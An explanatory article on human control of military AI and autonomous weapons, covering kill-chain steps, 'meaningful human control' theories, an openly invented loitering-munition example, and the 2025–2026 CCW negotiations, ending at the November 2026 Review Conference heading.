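# Human control of military AI, and whether automated counter-insurgency and security forces can do without people

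## What does it mean for a human to control a weapon?

Human control of military AI concerns the decisions that people keep when armed forces use software to find, choose or fire on targets. Even before the current wave of AI, the US military had fielded weapons that could complete an attack with some independence after a person fired them, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Since then, cheap drones and image recognition have brought such functions into ordinary ground fighting, and software now does much of the staff work of choosing targets. States have argued about human control for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Police and internal security forces can buy much of the same technology, but they work under different rules.

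"Control" of a weapon can mean very different things. A pilot who steers a drone into a truck controls a weapon, and so, in some sense, does an officer who switched one on two hours ago and is no longer monitoring it.

### One attack, step by step

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence from noticing a target to checking the result. In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Because that list has no separate step for permission, a slightly different division is more useful for discussing control: find, identify, select, approve, strike and assess.

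Suppose a reconnaissance drone films an armoured vehicle under trees behind the front. An analyst used to have to spot the vehicle in the footage. In Ukraine, a program called Avengers, built into the army's Delta battle-management system, now analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and, according to the ministry's figures, detects 70% of enemy equipment in real time.

The next step is to identify whether an object is a tank or a tractor, whose it is, and whether anyone lives in the house beside it. An image classifier can attempt to tell a tank from a tractor, but working out whether the house is occupied may need people who have watched the place for some time. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, describes how forces used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like before they planned an operation. Such measures reduced civilian casualties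 with no apparent harm to the mission. CNA concludes that human control works best when it covers the whole targeting process.

Selection means choosing this vehicle over others and choosing a weapon to hit it with. Software can rank both the targets and the weapons. A person with the authority then approves or rejects the attack, and the Ukrainian ministry's stated rule is that a human makes this final decision. To carry out the strike, a pilot may fly a drone into the vehicle, or a missile may guide itself there, with or without a way to call it off. Afterwards somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to fire again. This last step is easy to neglect, but it is when people find out that they misidentified a target, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank.

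When people coordinated all this by hand, 15 to 20 minutes or more could pass between an observer's sighting and the first shot. The ministry wants AI to shorten every step so that the target has less time to move. But the delay also gave an officer a chance to ask again about the house.

Before a drone takes off, people at several levels of command have already decided where to fight and for what purpose. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* distinguishes three of these levels. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons.

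### Three kinds of system

A remotely operated weapon is one that a person controls from somewhere else. A common example in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the crew needed to hit one target with one FPV drone at three to six people. They include a pilot for each drone involved, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most such drones crash or drift off course if their radio link is jammed, which gives armies a strong practical reason to want drones that can complete an attack without one.

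A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve, and does not fire weapons itself. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to American forces. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces Maven to a 2017 Pentagon project with Google that used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems do related work with satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

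An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Sari (2026), the US government and the chair of the UN talks both use similar wording. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft that hunts for radars and carries a warhead. It can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch, according to *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), an article in WJLTA, a Washington law journal. Its crew choose when and where to send it, but the radar it dives on may have been off when they made that choice. This worries the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which warned in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where.

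It is less clear whether any army has fielded something more general, a drone that plans its own route, finds a target and works out how to strike it. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

Decision-support software can also easily become part of an autonomous weapon. If a targeting program is connected to a fleet of armed drones and the approval step is removed, the system selects and attacks targets by itself, even if no single drone could. CSIS therefore wants the official definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that directs the drones. This is sensible, because the definition already depends on what people do rather than on what the machine is made of.

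### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists mostly describe the human role with three phrases about a "loop", which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats as a general name for a decision-making process. A weapon with a person *in the loop* attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. A weapon with a person *on the loop* attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. A weapon with people *out of the loop* runs unsupervised after activation.

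Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches the first two phrases to the official American categories "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous". This causes some confusion because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. American policy also doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made that point about the directive's earlier version, and the 2023 version keeps the looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

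Labels such as "in the loop" are a poor measure of how much a person decides. A soldier who approves targets from a list that Maven has drawn up is in the loop, but Maven has already found, identified and ranked the targets before she sees them. She may also have little time to review each one. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that in an American exercise 20 soldiers with Maven handled a targeting workload that had occupied 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a contributor to the debate over *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, warns that people tend to accept such recommendations without checking the evidence, which psychologists call automation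 bias.

Officers might study a stretch of empty sea for a day, set a boundary and a time limit, and launch an autonomous weapon against any warship inside it. They are out of the loop when it strikes, but they have arguably decided more than some operators who are in the loop. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, defends the lawfulness of many such uses on this ground, provided that people follow steps like those in NATO's doctrine and keep the decisions about when and how to use the weapon. The argument is good for empty sea, but it weakens as more people enter the area and as more time passes since anyone last checked it.

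Some weapons can fit several of the official definitions, depending on which mode they are in. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which defends against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

The meaning of "select" in the definitions is also uncertain. Heather Roff, a researcher whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed, asked whether it might only mean "detect". For semi-autonomous weapons, the Pentagon requires an operator to have selected either an individual target or a "specific target group". That group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Tan considers a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds no clear answer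 in the directive on whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. It is equally unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for what followed.

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", meaning control in substance and not only in form. People disagree about what would satisfy that standard.

### Rules for soldiers, rules for police

Many of the judgments a person in the kill chain has to make are legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target,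 to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These rules permit a great deal. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep. A commander may launch a strike that they know will probably kill bystanders, as long as the deaths would not be excessive, and there is no fixed measure of what counts as excessive.

A police officer may do neither. Under human-rights law, police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", as the UN's Basic Principles of 1990 put it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the examples of a bomber about to set off a bomb and a hostage-taker about to kill. The danger must be imminent. Officers must normally identify themselves and give a warning first, and they may not shoot someone just for belonging to an armed gang. The Basic Principles are not a treaty,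 but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* reports wide agreement that many of their key norms bind states anyway. Political instability or a public emergency does not suspend them.

A weapon that attacks tanks has to recognise a kind of object, whereas one that met the police standard would have to recognise that a particular person is about to kill somebody and that no lesser force will stop him.

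Counter-insurgency, a government's effort to defeat an armed movement that lives among the population and depends on it, involves both war and policing. Troops fighting an organised armed group in a war operate under the rules of war. The same troops also search houses, run checkpoints and face angry crowds, which is police work under the stricter rule. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer. Lawyers disagree about when each set of rules applies, and a patrol may have to decide in seconds.

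*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) uses a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009 to make a former US Army Ranger's case for human judgement. But soldiers' judgement also fails, and the title refers to one such error.

### Four ways to remove the operator

Talk of "removing the human operator" can refer to any of four changes:

1. Taking people out of danger. The operator still decides, from somewhere safer.
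2. Needing fewer people. The same amount of force takes a smaller staff or crew.
3. Taking people out of the decision. The machine selects and attacks, and nobody approves the particular target.
4. Leaving nobody able to refuse. No soldier, technician or officer remains whose "no" would stop the attack.

Few people object to the first change, which keeps crews out of danger. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on 2 April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. A drone would have needed no rescue. But keeping a crew safe does not make it smaller, and each FPV strike still takes three to six people. Maven makes the second change without the third, at least on paper, because it needs far fewer staff but a person still approves the targets. Harpy makes the third without the fourth, because nobody selects the particular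 radar it attacks, but a crew still has to launch it and can refuse.

The fourth change is more about power than technique. Rulers have sometimes lost power because soldiers or police refused to fire on a crowd or went over to the other side. Such defection needs people in the chain, and too many of them for the ruler to hand-pick the obedient. The second change can therefore bring a country close to the fourth without any autonomous weapons. If twenty people can do the work of 2,000, a government that wants an atrocity has to find only twenty who are willing. Conversely, an army could leave many individual targets to machines but keep crews, armourers and commanders whose refusal would ground all the machines.

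## When is human control meaningful?

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

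The British campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements a month later and asked what sort of control the minister had promised. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre (2015), credits the group with the first use of the phrase. The word "meaningful" matters because "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, somebody sets some of the mission's parameters before launch.

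Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In 2015 Article 36 added that control requires more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

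The group wanted this control over *individual attacks*. One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon made several attacks that each needed a separate, timely look at the target and its surroundings. As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words about individual attacks. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that it had become unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a crew might have excellent control over a drone's takeoff, flight and landing but very little control over which car it hits.

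### One munition, two search areas

An invented case makes the competing accounts easier to compare. A brigade has a loitering munition that works like the Harpy, but it dives on armoured vehicles that its software recognises instead of on radars. The crew can only choose the area it searches and for how long. Nobody approves the dive, and the crew cannot call the munition back.

All the figures here are invented too. At launch there are three civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and over an hour two more per square kilometre drive in. The munition gets a look at all of them, and its software mistakes 1% of them for armoured vehicles. The expected number of false matches is then:

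area × (vehicles per km² at launch + arrivals per km² per hour × hours) × false-match rate

For 20 square kilometres and one hour, this is 20 × (3 + 2) × 0.01 = 1. For 2 square kilometres it is 0.1.

| Area and time | False-match rate | Civilian vehicles | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 1 hour | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 2 km², 1 hour | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
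| 2 km², 15 minutes | 1% | 7 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 2 km², 1 hour | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 65% |

The munition has one warhead, so it can hit only one vehicle. The last column is therefore the best guide to a single flight in which no real target appears first. Its figures rest on the assumption that the software's errors are independent.

Shrinking the area cuts the expected errors to a tenth without anyone having to approve a strike. Real traffic would probably fall slightly less, because a small area has more edge for its size. Shortening the flight helps less in this case, because most of the cars were already there at launch. If the brigade closed the road and the area was empty, the expected errors would be zero whatever the software's error rate.

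A smaller area also contains fewer tanks, so to use one well, the brigade has to find out roughly where the tanks are before launching anything. This may be the most important way a tight limit adds human control.

But at 10%, an army that flew the smaller mission a hundred times without meeting a real target would still expect to hit about ten civilian vehicles. The bottom row shows that a worse error rate can easily cancel the benefit of a smaller area. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that such failures can be hard to detect. Errors can also cluster. If every farmer in the district drives the same tractor and the software mistakes it for a troop carrier, an average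 error rate of 1% measured elsewhere does not predict how often the software will be wrong there.

Limits on area and time are two of the measures that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommend in a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They trace users' uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit to the fact that its surroundings trigger it, and they sort the remedies into three types:

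- *Controls on the weapon's parameters* restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the effects, and add fail-safes such as self-destruction outside the permitted area.
- *Controls on the environment* keep civilians away with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones.
- *Controls through human–machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch it off.

Boulanin and colleagues expect armies to need some combination of these in every foreseeable case. An abort switch on the brigade's munition would help, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the radio link. The limit on area would still work, as long as the munition could still determine its position. For weapons that attack only objects such as tanks, Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make users certain enough that civilians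 are safe. They are much stricter about weapons that attack people, since a soldier can surrender at any moment.

Supervision also takes staff. The study cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer overall. One munition with one payload would need three people, and ten such munitions would need twenty-one.

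### What the crew has to know

Horowitz and Scharre ask readers to imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires a weapon with each press but hardly controls it. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, but still makes a judgement based on what he or she knows about the missile and the situation.

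Horowitz and Scharre draw three components of meaningful control from cases like these. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators are properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

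If the brigade has counted the cars and measured the false-match rate in this terrain, launching into the larger area is an informed decision, but a terrible one, because the officers know the munition will probably dive on a civilian vehicle unless it meets a tank first. By this account, they have meaningful control and are using it to make an attack that is very likely unlawful. A brigade that launches into the smaller area without knowing either number lacks meaningful control, even if the attack happens to go well. Meaningful control in this sense depends mainly on what people know, so having it does not make an attack safe.

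The crew also need information that isn't in the table. The munition might correctly recognise a tank parked beside a crowded house. Proportionality then depends on who is in the house, and the crew can't learn that from a low false-match rate.

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and campaigners, set out a stricter standard. It required full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. The brigade's munition fails this standard in both areas because nobody can call it back.

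### Whose reasons does the weapon follow?

Philosophers have approached the question through responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from stepping outside to help a stranger can see the reason to help but cannot act on it. The paper extends this theory to machines with two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

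Tracking means that the whole system, including the weapon and the people around it, responds to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. The test for this is counterfactual and is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that passes would detect children at the target if they were there, register their absence if they were not, and change its behaviour accordingly. One image classifier seemed excellent at telling wolves from huskies until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so despite its good results it was not tracking what its users cared about.

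The brigade's commander wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles that are still in the fight and have no civilians next to them, but the munition responds only to how a vehicle looks. If a tank's crew climb out and surrender, the commander's reason for the attack disappears and the munition dives anyway. It therefore tracks the commander's reasons poorly in both areas. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, however, designers can improve control by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could have a lane to itself. A small search area with a closed road similarly makes many of the situations that the munition would mishandle less likely, though it does little to protect a crew that surrenders.

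Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person must understand both. For example, a munition's developers may know that its software was trained only on data from forests, but think the army is responsible for checking whether it suits the terrain. The officers may agree that this is their job, but believe the software works everywhere. If the munition then hits a bus, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone was sincere. This is called a responsibility gap.

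Neither condition requires anyone to approve each strike. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a strike because of decisions made before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore partly agree with Roorda, who relies on NATO's targeting procedures. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may not be able to assess everything necessary, including the munition's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and the crew's training.

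Their account implies that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians, in order to gain an advantage, has it under meaningful control. They accept this odd consequence, and think meaningful control is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient.

### Control by a whole organisation

The accounts so far mostly require a person who understands the attack, but such a person may be hard to find in a modern air force. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that any analysis should begin with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. Ekelhof's blog post for the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), draws on the same research and describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

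Before the pilot takes off, other people approve the target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend the weapons. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch at the time suggested by the bomb's computer. The bomb then steers itself to its coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal analysis. This role looks uncomfortably like that of the person with the light bulb, though air forces consider it routine.

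Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among the intelligence staff, lawyers, planners, commanders and pilot, so it is a mistake to look for meaningful control in the operator alone. The test is whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. For the brigade's munition, this would mean asking who counted the cars, who drew the search area, who tested the software and who had the authority to cancel the flight.

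This describes military practice well, but it would be easy to abuse as a standard, because each person could point to somebody else's part of the decision. Boulanin and colleagues insist that earlier involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, when people can judge the specific attack. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) also rejects the view that control at the planning stage is enough. The two cases differ in an important way too. Somebody in the air force chose that particular compound, but nobody in the brigade chose the particular vehicle that the munition hits, even if everyone's contributions are added together.

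In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "control" assumes people micro-manage fairly simple machines, and they would replace it with "command". Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. In principle, the brigade's munition fits this pattern, since the commander gives it a target type, an area and a time limit.

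But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant ordered to destroy the tanks in an area would notice that their crews had abandoned them and that families were sheltering behind them, while a munition given the same order would not. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

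### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful" is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become a platitude that only appeared to resolve the matter. Amoroso and Tamburrini support the requirement, but admit in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters have not settled what it demands. Delegates at the UN talks have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is not much more precise.

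One reply is that the law of war already relies on a similar standard in the proportionality rule, which bans "excessive" harm. In a related argument, Article 36 said in 2013 that such rules need the moral judgement of individual people, and that the law develops as people argue over how to apply them. This seems a fair answer to the claim that a vague phrase can never be law. It is weaker as a defence of this phrase now, because military lawyers have long experience of arguing about proportionality, whereas the accounts above differ even on whether the thing being controlled is a weapon, an attack or an organisation.

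In recent work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that meaningful human control lacks measurable criteria, and they say much the same of the American standard of appropriate human judgement. They propose tests for whichever principle states choose, including performance benchmarks for each task, stress tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment. In the brigade's case, somebody would have to measure the false-match rate in the local terrain before launch and keep checking it afterwards.

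*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes further and proposes a score for human control. It gives weights of 0.25 each to how well the state using the weapon understands it and can predict its actions, 0.30 to whether the state can override them, and 0.10 each to having time to intervene and being able to audit decisions later. A weapon that nobody can recall, like the brigade's munition, would score nothing for override and could reach at most 0.70 out of 1. The paper concerns cyber weapons and presents the weights as illustrative, having found no published attempt to establish the relative weights of these five factors. A weighted score also lets good records partly make up for unpredictable behaviour, which the people at risk from the weapon would probably not accept.

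Campaigners doubt that testing is enough to make control meaningful. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN talks in March, Stop Killer Robots agreed that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its context of use is a key part of meaningful control. But it argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. It believes that many of the more complex ones could not be under meaningful human control at all. If that is right, a precise test would not be enough to bring the brigade's munition under meaningful control, because the measured error rate might not hold in actual use.

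### Is the standard stricter than the one for artillery and mines?

Horowitz and Scharre object that ICRAC's 2014 standard would rule out long-accepted ways of fighting. People have attacked targets without a full, live picture of them since at least the invention of the catapult, and they have long used weapons, such as slings, that they could not recall after release. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a human supervises, without anyone pressing a button for each shot. They have used these systems for decades with little controversy. Governments would not accept a definition that outlawed all of this, and it would miss what is new about autonomy.

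The objection mostly does not apply to Article 36's version. That version requires *adequate* information, which Horowitz and Scharre prefer to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and it does not require that people be able to stop every attack after launch.

Artillery crews often cannot see their target either, but somebody has chosen where the shell should land, and it lands soon after they fire. If they miss, it usually lands near that point. The munition can hit any car in 20 square kilometres that its software misidentifies as a target, up to an hour after launch. This is a difference of degree, because if the brigade limited the search to one field and two minutes, the munition would be much like a shell, and it would be hard to object to one and not the other.

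Mines are a harder comparison because the victim sets them off, perhaps long after the people who laid them have left. Critics of the American definition of autonomous weapons say it is broad enough to cover naval mines. But Boulanin and colleagues note that exclusion zones, barriers and warnings already restrict the use of sea mines and anti-vehicle mines. The comparison therefore supports limits on where and when the munition can search.

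Simmons-Edler and colleagues distinguish old autonomous weapons from those that depend on machine learning. They regard the early Harpy as predictable because its tracking functions are simple. Its engineers can say which radar signals will attract it. But nobody can list all the images that the software in the brigade's munition would mistake for a tank, so the brigade can rely on the 1% figure only in conditions like those in which it was measured.

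## What have governments agreed about human control?

By the end of 2026, the 128 states in the CCW had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on a statement that lawful use requires "control and human judgment". They had not agreed to make either binding. The best-known national rule, a US Department of Defense directive, is only the department's own policy, which it can rewrite or cancel.

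### Why one state can stop a treaty

The CCW is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. This veto is probably part of why Russia and the United States take part. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records that South Africa wanted treaty negotiations to begin but warned against moving them to another forum, because only the CCW brings in states with such different security interests. However, a text that all these states accept may not require much of any of them.

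States first put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013, and a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed them since 2017. In 2023, states asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as delegations debated it.

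### The draft of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if the operator set the type of target beforehand, or if it only damages objects. According to SIPRI, most states wanted to drop "lethal" from the definition, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it.

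The draft prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and of weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics.
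- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The brigade's munition from the previous section could probably meet the draft's requirements. It attacks only armoured vehicles, and the crew sets the area and the time. Nobody can recall it, but the draft would allow a self-destruct mechanism instead. It would be harder to show that the crew can "adequately" anticipate the effects, and the draft sets no threshold for that. Armies might disagree about whether a false-match rate of 1% is adequate.

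Human Rights Watch went further in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asking for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control and saying that the substance mattered more than the term. It also wanted the chair to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it.

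In his draft of July 2026, the chair restored similar wording but removed the restriction to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected to that removal with the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. This risk is much lower for a tank or a warship.

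### Does the word order matter?

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. The chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows why the change in wording mattered to delegations.

Israel supported the change, arguing that the old phrase, taken as a single idea, suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require.

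Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" would suggest that a machine could control itself. Its delegate pointed out that it is people who limit the area and duration of a weapon's use and keep the ability to switch it off. Norway was also sceptical, but would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

The more important disagreement was over how long the human role lasts. Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible for an air-defence system that has seconds to respond. Norway answered that it meant only that if the law requires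 a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

If a line of refugees' cars drove into the brigade's search area ten minutes after launch, the crew's inability to recall the munition would be a serious problem under Norway's wording. Israel wanted the text to focus on whether the weapon's use complies with the law, and to recognise measures people take beforehand. Under that approach, the officers' care before launch might be enough.

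The United States had proposed another phrase in March, "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Pakistan's delegate gave probably the best reply to this way of thinking, which is that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met it whatever the weapon can do.

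The ICRC took a middle position. It said that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon. This seems the most workable of the proposals, because it could allow an air-defence gun that fires by itself for a few seconds but would count heavily against a munition that searches a busy district for an hour.

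### What disappeared in the last week

On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers.

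More cuts followed before the group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table compares it with the December draft, based on accounts of the changes from delegates and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

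| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Standard for lawful use | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrower: the law that governs armed conflict |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
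| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| System changes its own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Left for later talks |

The wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the chair had restored in July, was also removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Israel had openly asked for several of the changes, including a narrower legal standard and a looser rule on mission parameters. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

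Much of the text survived. When the chair presented the report on 8 September, he listed the definition, the prohibitions, the requirement of control and human judgement with an explanation of how people exercise it, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. The text replaces the words on predictability with a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise it.

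The definition may be the most useful result. As recently as March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reported that international forums had no agreed definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the test is what a system is *capable of* doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its main function is something else.

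He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the Pentagon's "specific target group". It means a group, such as a particular formation, that has been identified by the people planning or carrying out the attack. If they only name a class of target and the weapon picks from it, the weapon is still autonomous. The brigade's munition looks for any armoured vehicle, so it is clearly autonomous under this definition. Tan's question about a known formation that scatters before the drones arrive is still open.

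Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that, in its view, the text's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also interpreted "must" as binding each state only to obligations it already has. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty. A consensus that a state can join on these terms commits it to very little, though it gives later negotiators a common text.

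### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. States had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

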